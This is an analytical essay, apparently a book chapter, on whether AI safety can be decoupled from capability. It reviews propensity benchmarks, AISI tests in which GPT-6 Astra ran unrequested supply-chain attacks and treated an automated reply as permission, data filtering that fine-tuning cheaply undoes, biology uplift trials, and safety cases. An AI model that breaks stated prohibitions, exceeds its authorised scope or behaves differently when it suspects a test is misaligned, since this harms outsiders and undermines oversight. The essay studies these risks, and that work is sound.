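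Even if no AI ever had a goal of its own, people could still use AI for theirs. Andreessen rejects four of the five risks he discusses, but he agrees with the fifth, that AI will make it easier for criminals, terrorists and hostile governments to do bad things. He also grants that the same capabilities make AI dangerous when bad people use it and powerful when good people do. This is premise 2 of the dilemma, almost word for word. So Andreessen is a counterexample to the claim that people who call AI safe must think it weak, but only if "safe" means that AI won't turn on us by itself.

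His answer to misuse is to enforce existing laws and to use AI for defence. Hacking, bank theft and making bioweapons are already crimes, so he thinks the authorities should prevent them where possible and otherwise prosecute them. This works fairly well for bank theft, where a court can punish the thief and perhaps recover the money, but badly for a pandemic, because a conviction can't revive the victims and the threat of one hardly deters an attacker who expects to die.

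Defensive AI is the stronger half of the answer. Andreessen has no doubt that a world full of AI will be much safer than today's, but he gives no evidence that defenders will usually defeat attackers. He also wants no regulatory barriers to open-source AI. Open models would help defenders, but nobody could recall a dangerous one once attackers had copies.

Andreessen also expects AI to have a great deal of power. In a passage about censorship, he writes that AI is "highly likely to be the control layer for everything in the world". Narayanan and Kapoor's plan was to keep capable systems away from that sort of control. Because Andreessen expects AI to have it, the safety of the future he expects depends almost entirely on the people who give AI its orders.

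A machine that wants nothing would be more dangerous in some hands than one with wants of its own. Governments that want to use force against their own people have always needed other people to carry out their orders, and those people sometimes refuse. During the August 1991 coup attempt in Moscow, members of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed. An AI that did as it was told would remove this check.

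Andreessen's own greatest fear is of this kind. He worries that China will win the race for AI, because he thinks its Communist Party sees the technology as a means of controlling the population. Patel objected that much of the harm from China getting there first would come from its neglect of alignment. But the Party has strong reasons to make AI follow its instructions, since a system that ignored them could also ignore its censorship rules. If the Party succeeded, the concern would shift away from the AI escaping its makers and towards how they would use it.

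## Whether more capable models behave worse in tests

Researchers can test how well an AI model follows instructions by giving it a simulated job, forbidding a harmful action that would help it finish, and counting how often it takes that action anyway. If more capable models broke the rule more often, premise 3 of the dilemma would look stronger. The harms in these tests range from stereotypes in short stories to simulated attacks on other people's software, and none directly measures the risk of a catastrophe.

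### A forbidden tool that works

*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 language models as agents. Each model gets a role, a task and two tools that can supposedly both complete the task. One tool is safe, and the other does something dangerous, such as giving the agent extra privileges so that it can read log files. The instructions forbid the dangerous tool and explain what damage it would do.

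Every correct call to the safe tool returns an error, and the model learns that the fault isn't its own. It can keep trying, give up or use the forbidden tool. Meanwhile, increasingly senior people send it up to 12 increasingly urgent messages, which may warn of a deadline, lost revenue or its replacement. Combining 979 scenarios with six kinds of pressure gives 5,874 tests. They cover cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and self-proliferation, in which an AI copies itself or gathers resources without permission.

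The researchers only simulate the tools, so a model needs no skill in hacking or virology to choose the dangerous one. The test is meant to measure propensity separately from capability.

A model fails a test if it uses the forbidden tool at any point. Its score is the percentage of tests it fails in each of the four areas, averaged over the areas. OpenAI's o3, for example, failed 6.7% of the tests in biology, 11.7% in chemistry, 14.7% in cybersecurity and 8.8% in self-proliferation:

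(6.7 + 11.7 + 14.7 + 8.8) ÷ 4 ≈ 10.5

That was the lowest score. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest, 79.0%, and the average was 46.9%. Without any pressure messages, the average was 18.6%.

These figures don't measure how often models misbehave in ordinary use, where the safe tool usually works. A single lapse in as many as 156 turns counts as a failure. If a model had a 5% chance of giving in at each of the 13 stages (one before the messages and one after each message), it would score about 49%. But the models that gave in usually did so early, so the length of the test explains only part of the high scores.

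Sehwag and colleagues measured general capability using Elo ratings from LMArena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. The correlation between Elo and safety, defined as 100 minus the score, was about 0.10, so differences in Elo would account for only about 1% of the variation in safety. The researchers conclude that capability is "largely decoupled" from safety propensity.

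Even the direction of this correlation is unclear. The main text gives 0.10 for Elo and safety, but the scatter plot's caption gives it for Elo and the harmful score, which would reverse the meaning. The discrepancy hardly matters, because with only 12 models a rough 95% interval runs from −0.50 to 0.64, so more capable models could be considerably safer or considerably more dangerous.

Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 were both leading models, but Gemini used the forbidden tool more than seven times as often as o3. Qwen 3 8B, a small model, scored 75.2%, nearly as badly as Gemini. A capable model can therefore have a fairly low propensity to use forbidden tools, and how its developer trains it probably matters a great deal.

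Some of the low scores depended partly on the tool's name, though. When the researchers gave the dangerous tool a harmless-sounding name but kept the warnings, o4-mini's score rose from 15.8% to 59.3%, and o3's from 10.5% to 40.3%. When asked whether they were allowed to use the dangerous tool, the models answered "no" more than 99% of the time on average. This counts against Pinker's argument that a clever machine would understand what we want, because these models understood the prohibition and often ignored it.

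### Other harms, other correlations

In *StereoTales*, Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues (2026) studied a much milder harm. They had 23 models write about 650,000 short stories in ten languages. Each prompt fixed one fact about the main character, such as their religion or income, and the researchers recorded the other traits the model gave the character. They counted an association if it was statistically significant and the trait appeared at least twice as often as usual. A panel of 247 people in Britain then judged which associations reinforced harmful stereotypes, such as linking Jewish characters with financial jobs.

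Every model produced between 20 and 45 harmful associations. Across the 21 models in the comparison with Elo, capability correlated with the number of harmful associations at 0.49. Le Jeune and colleagues call this correlation weak, but it would account for about a quarter of the variation.

Ma, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HarmProfile*, looked at what models write once their safety training has failed. They collected more than 80,000 harmful texts from 23 models by giving the models technical tasks that led them to write such material. They scored how severe and usable each model's texts were, and how wide a range of harmful content they covered. The correlation with Elo was 0.35 for harmfulness (not statistically significant) and 0.55 for range (statistically significant).

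Ma and colleagues conclude that both grow with capability, but their evidence is much better for range. Within Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 family, the two smallest models scored 0.45 and 0.40 for harmfulness, and the three larger ones scored between 0.61 and 0.66. This comparison removes most of the differences between developers. But HarmProfile doesn't measure how often models fail. A model that writes better will probably also write a better fraudulent email, even if it is no more likely to agree to write one.

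The intervals in this table are rough calculations from the published correlations and the number of models.

| Test | Harm measured | Models | Correlation with Elo | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PropensityBench | Using a forbidden tool | 12 | 0.10 (direction unclear) | −0.50 to 0.64 |
| StereoTales | Number of harmful associations | 21 | 0.49 | 0.07 to 0.76 |
| HarmProfile | Harmfulness of texts | about 18 | 0.35 | −0.14 to 0.70 |
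| HarmProfile | Range of harmful content | about 18 | 0.55 | 0.11 to 0.81 |

The number of models for HarmProfile, about 18, is inferred from its p-values. The intervals are calculated as if the models were independent, but several come from the same developer, so the real uncertainty is larger.

A true correlation of 0.3 would fit all four results, so the studies may not disagree. If they do, it may be because they measure different things. A model's habits when writing stories may have little to do with whether it breaks a rule under pressure.

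Elo is also an imperfect measure of capability because it partly reflects what users like. Users may prefer a model that refuses less, and such a model may also produce more harmful content. A model that invents more detailed characters might please users and also give researchers more associations to count. Either effect could produce a positive correlation even if greater intelligence doesn't cause any harm.

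Small samples can also mislead. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), an audit of safety tests for agents, found a correlation of −0.45 between capability and results on a misalignment test across 21 models. With 19 more models, the correlation shrank to −0.16. Models with similar capability differed in safety depending on which organisation made them, which fits the gap between o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

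### Better advice that is still unsafe

*HearsayBench* (Iranmanesh, Lotfi and colleagues, 2026) tested the advice that models give to people who can't freely use their rights. A stateless person, for instance, may risk detention by going to the police. The 400 requests for help don't state such constraints but give enough clues to infer them. When a child trapped in debt bondage at a brick kiln asked for help, models told him to communicate clearly with his father and practise mindfulness.

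An AI judge scored 15 models from 1 to 5 on several qualities. One of these, "Capability", measured whether the user could actually follow the advice, so it is called feasibility here. Claude Opus 4.8 scored higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on feasibility (3.63 versus 2.92) but slightly lower on safety (2.86 versus 2.95). Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.61 higher than Gemini 3 Flash on feasibility but only 0.11 higher on safety. No model averaged above 3.08 for safety.

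Iranmanesh and colleagues write that safety does not follow capability. That holds for those two comparisons but not for the whole table. In the published scores, feasibility and safety have a correlation of about 0.92 across all 15 models, and about 0.65 without the four weakest. OpenAI's models improved on both between GPT-5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, with feasibility rising from 2.75 to 4.17 and safety from 2.59 to 3.08. Better models generally give safer advice, but their safety improves much less than their feasibility, and even the best advice is often risky to follow.

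The weakest models had the lowest safety scores, even though they may have gained some points by giving vague answers, which are less likely to recommend anything dangerous. The high correlation is partly expected, because the same judge scored both qualities of the same answers.

There is some evidence that capability makes agents safer too. *LPS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that carry out long tasks on a computer, found that models better at following instructions were generally safer. The finding makes sense when the danger comes from carelessness or misreading a request, but it is less reassuring when a model understands a rule and breaks it.

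### Astra and Sol

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested whether OpenAI's models would attack outsiders without being asked. In *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026) gave the models difficult hacking exercises in which earlier attempts had failed. The instructions named the targets the models were allowed to attack, and internet access seemed to be available by accident. A model could try to reach its target through a supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software that other people maintain. Everything was simulated, so nobody was harmed.

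GPT-6 Astra carried out a supply chain attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). AISI had switched off OpenAI's cyber classifiers, one of the model's main safeguards, which are supposed to block such activity, so customers would probably see far fewer attacks.

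Clearer instructions made Astra attack much less often. In the ten scenarios where it had misbehaved most in early testing, it attacked in 26 of 50 runs. When the researchers added a sentence saying that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope, it attacked in 4 of 49. That is still a worrying rate for something the instructions clearly rule out.

In the same ten scenarios, Astra also asked for permission for a specific action in 82% of runs, which Sol and GPT-5.5 never did. It received only an automated message telling it to use its best judgement, and it treated this as permission in 44% of runs. Sometimes it noted in its reasoning that the message was probably automated.

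We can't tell how much of the gap between Astra and Sol is due to propensity. The 29.2% and 6.3% count only runs that reached the last stage of an attack, and models sometimes got stuck earlier, for example when trying to set up a false identity, so some of Sol's apparent restraint may have been lack of skill. *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026) found that across eight agents that operate phones, general performance correlated at 0.906 with producing any relevant action at a risky moment, but only at 0.239 with choosing safely among the relevant actions. Unless researchers count failures to act separately, an agent that can't find the right button will look safe.

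Astra may also have noticed that the exercise was a simulation and behaved differently because of it. Souly and colleagues think this may explain some of the attacks, but they still find the behaviour concerning. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) describes a similar case outside a simulation, in which Anthropic's Mythos 5, during an AISI test in July 2026, attempted a supply-chain attack on real people who had nothing to do with the test. Along with the Hugging Face incident the same month, this makes it hard to dismiss AISI's results as a product of the simulation, though neither incident shows how often Astra would do such a thing.

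In its own tests in realistic browsing and office settings, however, OpenAI found Astra significantly less likely than Sol to take misaligned and potentially destructive actions, such as making unauthorised transactions or losing data. OpenAI has an interest in a good result, but both findings could be true. Astra may be more careful with everyday work and more reckless when it can't complete a hard hacking task any other way. If so, a single number for its propensity to misbehave would not be much use.

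### When the same propensity does more harm

Even if capability had no effect on propensity, more capable models could still do more harm. Suppose a model meets 100,000 occasions on which a harmful action would help it, and attempts the action on 1% of them. If 5% of its attempts succeed, it completes 50 harmful actions:

100,000 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 50

Now suppose a better model attempts harm just as often but succeeds 60% of the time:

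100,000 × 0.01 × 0.60 = 600

Completed harms have risen twelvefold, although a test like PropensityBench would give both models the same score. Only the first of the three factors in the earlier formula has changed. To keep completed harms at 50, the developer would have to cut the rate of attempts from one in 100 to one in 1,200.

Those numbers are invented, but real success rates have risen by comparable amounts. The UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* puts AI's success rate on apprentice-level cybersecurity tasks at under 9% in 2023 and about 50% in 2025. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation, reports success rates on its easy hacking challenges of 14% for Sol and 63% for Astra. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*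 that Astra also took over AISI's hardest simulated network in all 11 completed runs, while Sol never did. A setup error gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended, and no security team was trying to stop them, so success against a real company would be harder.

A correlation near zero is also compatible with a high rate of harm. If every model in PropensityBench had used the forbidden tool 20 percentage points more often, the correlation with Elo would have been the same. A developer who wants to call a model safe needs to show that attempts are rare and that they become rarer as the model gets better at carrying them out.

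Astra completed unrequested attacks 4.6 times as often as Sol in AISI's simulation and succeeded 4.5 times as often on Irregular's easy challenges. Multiplying these figures to get about a 21-fold increase in harm would count some of Astra's skill twice, because completing an attack in AISI's simulation already took some skill.

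## Whether useful biology can be separated from dangerous biology

An AI model that never breaks a rule could still make the world more dangerous by teaching people how nature works. The physicist Michael Nielsen, in *ASI existential risk* (2025), argues that any system able to find powerful truths will also find dangerous ones nearby, because deep understanding of reality is "intrinsically dual use", meaning it serves both good and bad ends. Premise 2 of the dilemma, which Crawford supplied, is much the same claim about abilities. Nielsen adds a reason to think engineering can't solve the problem.

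Nielsen's main example is quantum mechanics, which helped produce much of modern molecular biology, materials science and semiconductors, and also helped lead to nuclear weapons. He thinks we couldn't have had those benefits without the weapons.

Nielsen gives a more specific reason for biology in *Which Future?* (2026). Gene therapists use modified viruses to carry genes into patients' cells, so they have to learn to control how a virus spreads and how the immune system responds to it. Someone who has learned to reduce such a property can often increase it too. Nielsen calls this a heuristic and says that whether deeper understanding does more good than harm is an empirical question about our universe, not a logical one.

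Nielsen also states a version of the dilemma. He writes that people who expect AI's capabilities to stay limited won't be concerned, but anyone who expects it to be extraordinarily capable has to rely on guardrails rather than a lack of capability. He doesn't expect the guardrails to last, because people will remove them or build models without them.

A model could also be very capable in general but ignorant of one dangerous subject. Nielsen can rule this out only if nobody can remove the dangerous knowledge without losing much of the useful knowledge. The example of quantum mechanics doesn't establish this. Chip designers and bomb designers both rely on the theory, but a chip designer doesn't need to know how to build a bomb, so everybody could forget the details of bomb design and we would still have chips. The example is better evidence for a different worry, that someone who understands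 the theory well enough could work out the missing details again.

### Models that never read the dangerous parts

Researchers can test whether useful biology can be separated from dangerous biology by removing selected material from a model's training text. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained several language models from scratch on filtered text. Each had 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), which is small compared with leading models. The stricter filter dropped every document that contained at least two terms from a list associated with biological threats. This removed about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training and 9% in the final stage. In the final stage, a milder version used a second program to keep harmless documents that the list had flagged.

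O'Brien and colleagues then asked the models multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to weapons but fairly harmless in itself. The standard set of questions is easy to game, since always picking the longest answer scores 46%, while random guessing among four answers would score 25%. They therefore threw out questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and added a harder format in which the model rates each answer separately. In that format, the filtered models did about as well as chance. Their scores on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading hardly changed.

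The filter also lasted longer than other safeguards. Anyone with a copy of a model can fine-tune it, or train it further on material of their choice, and a few hundred steps usually undo a safeguard that developers add after the main training. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of relevant text. Fine-tuning on unrelated text didn't bring the knowledge back at all.

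But 10,000 steps is not much training. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), estimate that the computing power to reverse the filter would cost less than $100. O'Brien and colleagues accept that a few thousand extra steps cost an attacker very little, and they expect the main obstacle to be finding good training material. They had no trouble attacking their own models because they could use an existing collection, which, together with its test questions, had cost its creators more than $200,000.

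The filtered models could also use information they had never learned, answering questions well about a scientific paper when the researchers gave them a summary of it. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find the right paper could read it themselves, so the model may add little. That is fair if one paper contains the answer, but less reassuring if somebody has to combine many papers, which Nielsen describes as much of what an outstanding scientist does. A further safeguard, which scrambles the model's processing of harmful text, stopped the models from using the summaries, but none of the defences withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied information.

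Filtering training data seems to work for knowledge but not for behaviour. When other researchers removed toxic text, the resulting models were sometimes easier to talk into misbehaving. O'Brien and colleagues suspect the difference arises because a model needs precise facts, found in a small share of documents, to help with advanced biology, but needs none to be rude or to agree to a harmful request. If they are right, filtering lowers capability in one subject without changing the model's propensity to misbehave.

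### How close to the danger the cut can come

The relevant test of Nielsen's claim is how much neighbouring subjects are damaged. Unchanged common-sense scores are weak evidence against it, since he never claimed that dangerous biology is tied to common sense. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), Rathi and Radford tried to remove medicine from language models while keeping biology. They chose medicine as a harmless substitute because their models, with at most 1.8 billion parameters, were too small to have dangerous abilities worth measuring.

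They removed single words and phrases instead of whole documents. Their largest filtered model scored about as well as chance on two sets of questions from medical exams. It did slightly worse than an unfiltered model in biology, and no worse in other sciences or the humanities. On medical text it performed like an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing power, compared with about 1/30 when they removed whole documents. So the filtering did harm biology, the neighbouring subject, as Nielsen would expect, but only slightly.

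The filter also had a larger effect on larger models. Maiwald and colleagues, several of whom work at the UK AI Security Institute, found the same pattern in models that learn from the sequences of building blocks in proteins, much as chatbots learn from words. Biologists use such models to predict how a mutation will change a protein. The researchers trained versions with 8 million to 3 billion parameters, some of them without any viral proteins, and compared the predictions with laboratory measurements. The table shows how much the correlation between the two improved from the smallest model to the largest.

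| Proteins | Improvement without the filter | Improvement with the filter | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not from viruses | 0.232 | 0.231 | 99% |
| From viruses | 0.196 | 0.071 | 36% |

The 36% is uncertain, with a 95% interval from 13% to 60%, and most of the loss came from a single family of viruses. Still, as the models grew, they improved as usual with other proteins but much more slowly with viral ones, so the two skills were partly decoupled.

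In a model with 650 million parameters, Maiwald and colleagues compared a broad filter, which removed all viral proteins and their close relatives (4.8% of the data), with a narrow one, which removed only proteins from viruses that infect humans (0.11%). The narrow filter reduced the model's ability to predict viral sequences by about 63% as much as the broad filter did. The damage was also mostly limited to the families of viruses that the researchers had removed. Both results count against the idea that biology is too interconnected for anyone to remove a small part of it.

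Even the narrow filter removes useful knowledge. People who develop vaccines and gene therapies want models that understand viruses that infect humans. The experiment separates knowledge of those viruses from the rest of biology, but leaves open whether anyone can separate the dangerous facts about a virus from the facts that help to treat people. Nielsen's argument about turning a property up or down is most convincing on this question, and none of these experiments tests it.

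Nielsen makes a related complaint about Evo 2, an openly released model trained on the genomes of about 128,000 organisms. Its developers left out viruses that infect animals, plants and other organisms with complex cells, and the model is very poor at generating viruses that infect humans. But gene therapy companies need that ability, so they have a commercial reason to train it back in, and the developers have released everything needed to do this. Nielsen concludes that "this isn't a serious approach to safety".

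The later experiment supports his point about cost. Maiwald and colleagues fine-tuned their filtered models on the missing proteins and restored nearly all the lost performance, for less than $80 of computing time even with the largest model. Most of the relevant data is public, so an attacker wouldn't face the expense that O'Brien and colleagues hoped for. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations* (2025), an earlier study of open biological models, also stresses the limits of leaving data out.

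Larger models cost more to restore, but it is unclear whether this trend will help. Rathi and Radford found that larger language models needed less retraining as a share of their original training, while Maiwald and colleagues found that larger protein models needed more on one of their measures. Even a hundredfold increase on $80 would be only $8,000.

Filtering looks more useful for a model that stays on its developer's computers, where outsiders can't retrain it freely. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could give such a model a database of dual-use knowledge only when it works for trusted users. Vaccine researchers would keep the benefits, but safety would then depend on deciding correctly whom to trust rather than on the model's ignorance.

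### Working it out again

People discovered everything in the removed documents without having those documents to read, and a sufficiently capable AI might do the same. This is the main reason to doubt that results from small models will apply to the systems Nielsen worries about, which he assumes can outperform people at almost any intellectual task.

The protein experiment offers a little evidence on this question. Maiwald and colleagues trained a model with viral proteins filtered out of its data, then fine-tuned it on laboratory measurements of *non-viral* proteins, which the filter allowed. Its predictions about viruses also improved, from a correlation of 0.141 to 0.214. That closed 63% of the gap to the original unfiltered model, though only 33% on a separate set of tests.

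The unfiltered model also improved when it received the same extra training, and it stayed 0.091 ahead. Compared with that improved model, the filtered model had closed only about a fifth of the gap. If a certain level of skill is enough to do harm, the 63% matters more, because an attacker needs only that level, however good the unfiltered model has become.

To predict the sequences themselves well, though, the models needed examples from the same family of viruses, and didn't readily generalise from other families. This is mildly reassuring, but none of these models can plan a research project, search the literature or run an experiment, so their difficulty generalising is weak evidence about a system that can.

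Rediscovery would probably be slower in biology than in mathematics, because an AI can check each step of a proof on a computer but can't be sure how a virus it designs will behave until somebody tests it in living cells. If models become good enough at predicting that behavior, they will need fewer tests. Leaving out viral data makes these predictions worse, so it may still delay even a system that can do original research.

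The case for filtering is therefore an inability argument, unusual in that developers create the inability on purpose. As the protein models show, general progress doesn't automatically remove that inability. The argument fails once somebody supplies the missing data or the system can find the missing information itself.

### From a good answer to a working experiment

All these experiments measure what models know or can predict, but a person who wants to cause harm also needs materials, equipment and practical skill. Nielsen himself gives an example of how much these can matter. In the 1970s, remarks by the weapons designer Ted Taylor prompted at least two people to produce plausible designs for home-made nuclear weapons, but as far as Nielsen knows, nobody has built one. He thinks the bottleneck is the nuclear material, which governments still control fairly well.

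For biology, the relevant quantity is uplift, meaning how much better people do at a task with AI than with their other tools. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, measured it in a real laboratory. They recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use leading AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the filters that normally block dangerous biology were off.

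Between June and August 2025, the participants worked for up to 39 four-hour sessions on five tasks that together model making a virus from a known genetic sequence. They got a goal for each task but no instructions, and had to choose their own materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who judged the results didn't know who had used AI.

Four people with AI completed the core sequence of three tasks (5.2%), compared with five people without AI (6.6%). A difference of one person is not evidence that AI made people worse. The group with AI had the higher success rate on four of the five tasks. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without, though this was not quite statistically significant.

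Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in a statistical model after the trial. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, so the true effect could be anything from a modest hindrance to a substantial help. They also divided the work into 22 smaller steps, and on 21 of them a larger share of the AI group succeeded. AI seems to have helped people start and make more progress, even though it didn't help more of them finish.

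The trial was too small to detect anything but a very large effect on the core sequence. The researchers had planned for about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish. At the rates they actually saw, an AI that doubled the odds of finishing would have produced a significant result only about 36% of the time, so they would probably have reported "no significant difference" even if AI had been quite useful.

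The trial is even weaker evidence about the models of late 2026. For most of it, participants used models such as o3 and Gemini 2.5, and GPT-5 was available only for about the last two weeks. The AI often got genetic sequences and materials wrong, and newer models may make such mistakes less often. The interval of 0.74 to 2.62 describes the uncertainty about novices using mid-2025 models, and it is not an upper bound on what a better model could do.

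The participants may also have got less out of the AI than they could have. They had four hours of training with it, and 40% never showed it a photograph of their work. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a hand movement is easier to copy from a video than from a description. People who used the AI more didn't do noticeably better at growing cells, so practice alone might not have been enough. A trained biologist might get more out of the AI, because an expert can ask sharper questions and notice wrong answers. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

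In other ways, the trial made the work easier than it would be for a real attacker. The researchers supplied a fully equipped laboratory and all the materials, simplified some of the tasks, and didn't ask anyone to join the steps into one project. Someone working alone would have to get the equipment and materials, do the full tasks and join the steps together without attracting attention. But an attacker could take longer than eight weeks, study in the evenings and ask other people for help, all of which the trial's rules prohibited.

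The low success rates also do not show that useful biology can be separated from dangerous biology. The tasks were ordinary laboratory work that students learn before they develop treatments, and AI helped only modestly with it. A model that becomes good at teaching these skills to students will be equally good at teaching them to anyone else it helps. Automated laboratories could make the skills less necessary.

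That would leave the controls outside the model, such as checks on who can buy synthetic DNA. Nielsen puts most of his hope in defences of this sort. He points out that we protect against house fires with safer materials, alarms and fire codes, not by trying to make matches that won't start them. The United States was spending more than $300 billion a year on such measures by 2014. He worries that such defences improve only as fast as institutions change, while AI may uncover new threats much faster.

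## One model released under two sets of safeguards

AI companies are releasing more capable models before those outside defences are in place. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released one model as two products, Claude Fable 5 for the general public and Claude Mythos 5 for vetted partners only. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) confirms that the two have the same weights, the numbers a model learns in training. They differ only in their safeguards.

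Anthropic calls Fable 5 safe for general use, but it thinks the same model without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors" who want chemical or biological weapons. The harms at issue are mass casualties from such weapons and severe cyberattacks. Anthropic therefore holds that the model has dangerous capabilities and that it is safe as released. If the dilemma were sound, those two claims would be inconsistent.

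### What the model can do without safeguards

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model has CB-1 capabilities if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use a known kind of weapon that could cause a catastrophe. It has CB-2 capabilities if it can replace the experts whose scarcity is now the main obstacle to developing new kinds. Anthropic treats the model as having CB-1 capabilities. It judges that the model falls short of CB-2, but much less clearly than earlier models did.

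The strongest sign of CB-2 capabilities came from an exercise in defending crops. Six biologists with PhDs each worked with an expert in using language models, and each pair had 16 hours to use Mythos 5 to plan a defence against a hypothetical engineered fungus. Three pairs included a specialist in plant diseases, but two of the other pairs produced better plans than all three. The judges estimated that such plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

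Six pairs is a very small sample. If specialist knowledge made no difference and the ranking were random, pairs without a specialist would take the top two places one time in five. The result therefore fits the model having made up for missing expertise, but it wouldn't be very surprising if specialists still had a modest advantage. No pair worked without the model, so the judges could only guess how much time it saved.

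Anthropic argues that the model falls short of CB-2 because it rarely proposed anything reviewers considered new and sometimes carried out plans despite noticing flaws in them. In another trial, five teams of three used it to plan a catastrophic attack on paper, and every plan had critical gaps. Anthropic could not check in a laboratory whether the model's biological designs would work. It still thinks the model can probably speed up expert teams developing new weapons and materially improve their chances of success. A model can therefore fall short of CB-2 and still be very dangerous if misused.

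In cybersecurity, Anthropic distinguishes models that help with known methods of attack but need people to run a large operation (Tier 1) from models that can run the whole operation alone and invent new methods (Tier 2). Anthropic puts Mythos 5 in Tier 1, although no model it has tested is better at hacking. One of its tests, ExploitBench, uses 41 flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and divides an attack into 16 steps. Mythos 5 completed 78% of the steps, compared with 40% for Claude Opus 4.8, the company's best public model until then. On more than half of the flaws, Mythos 5 got far enough to run arbitrary code.

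### Who gets which version

Fable 5's new safeguards are classifiers, separate AI systems that look for risky requests. They cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, developing leading language models, and distillation (training a competing model on Claude's answers). When a classifier triggers in Anthropic's apps, Opus 4.8 answers instead and the app tells the user. Programmers who connect to the model directly get a refusal unless they have set up a fallback. Anthropic reported in its launch announcement that more than 95% of sessions involved no fallback.

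The biology classifier is so broad that Fable 5 passes most questions about biology and chemistry to Opus 4.8. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Mowshowitz calls the range of biological questions that trigger it "sometimes comically" broad. In biology, the public therefore mostly gets an older and weaker model, and Anthropic has gained safety by giving up capability, as we would expect from the dilemma. In most other work, such as ordinary programming, users get nearly everything the model can do, which is much closer to really decoupling safety from capability.

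Anthropic first released Mythos 5 to members of Project Glasswing, a programme for organisations that defend critical software. These members use it without the cyber safeguards. Anthropic also planned to give selected biologists a version without the biology and chemistry safeguards but with the cyber ones. In both cases, safety depends largely on whether Anthropic has chosen the right people.

According to Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*, Anthropic suspended access to both versions on 12 June, three days after launch, following a US government directive on export controls. It later restored access, and on 1 September it used the same arrangement for the next model, according to its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1.

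Anthropic had several reasons for thinking the original release acceptable. It had offered outsiders rewards for breaking the safeguards, and in more than 1,000 hours of testing nobody found a universal jailbreak, meaning a method that gets round the safeguards on nearly any request. The cyber classifiers flagged 407 of 410 ExploitBench runs, though only after an average of 27 turns. Misaligned behaviour was about as rare as in Opus 4.8. Anthropic concluded that the risk of a catastrophe from new chemical or biological weapons was low but very uncertain, and higher than for any of its previous models.

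### The robber and the diamond

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is unlikely to cause serious harm in a particular setting. In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) sort the arguments a developer could use into four kinds. They illustrate them with a robber who might steal a diamond, where the robber stands for an AI system and the theft for a catastrophe.

An inability argument is like arguing that an unguarded diamond is safe because the only robber is an infant who can't walk yet. For an AI system, the argument is that it could not cause the catastrophe in any realistic setting, even if the developer published its weights and removed every restriction.

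In a control argument, the robber could steal the diamond if he were free, but he is in jail. Similarly, a developer might restrict and monitor an AI system.

In a trustworthiness argument, the robber is free and able to steal, but doesn't. A developer making this argument would have to show that its system behaves well in a wide range of tests and will keep doing so. That is hard, because users may search for jailbreaks more persistently than the testers did, and a rare input the tests missed may trigger bad behaviour. The system might also be pretending to behave well during the tests.

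In a deference argument, the head of a security company says the diamond is secure, and we have good reason to believe them. The equivalent for AI is a trustworthy AI adviser that judges safety at least as well as human experts.

Clymer and colleagues rate tests of dangerous capabilities, the usual basis for an inability argument, as potentially strong evidence that developers can gather now. But they think such arguments will fail for much more capable systems, because an AI that could do half of all cognitive work, measured by economic value, would probably have some dangerous abilities. This is premise 2 of the dilemma. They don't conclude that such an AI must be unsafe, but expect developers to move from inability arguments to arguments based on control, then trustworthiness and eventually deference.

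Anthropic's case for Fable 5 combines several of these arguments. The classifiers are a form of control, the low rate of misaligned behaviour supports a claim of trustworthiness, and the judgement about CB-2 is an inability argument. The fallback also depends partly on inability, since sending a dangerous question to Opus 4.8 helps only if the older model is too weak to do much harm with it or has adequate safeguards of its own. Anthropic also had Claude review its alignment assessment, which is a small step towards deference, but a company officer makes the final decision about how the model affects risk.

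Later work keeps parts of this scheme. In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) classify claims, arguments and evidence separately and expect the categories to overlap. They note that Buhl and colleagues still treat inability as a distinct kind of argument, and that Goemans and colleagues have written a template for arguing that a model cannot carry out dangerous cyberattacks.

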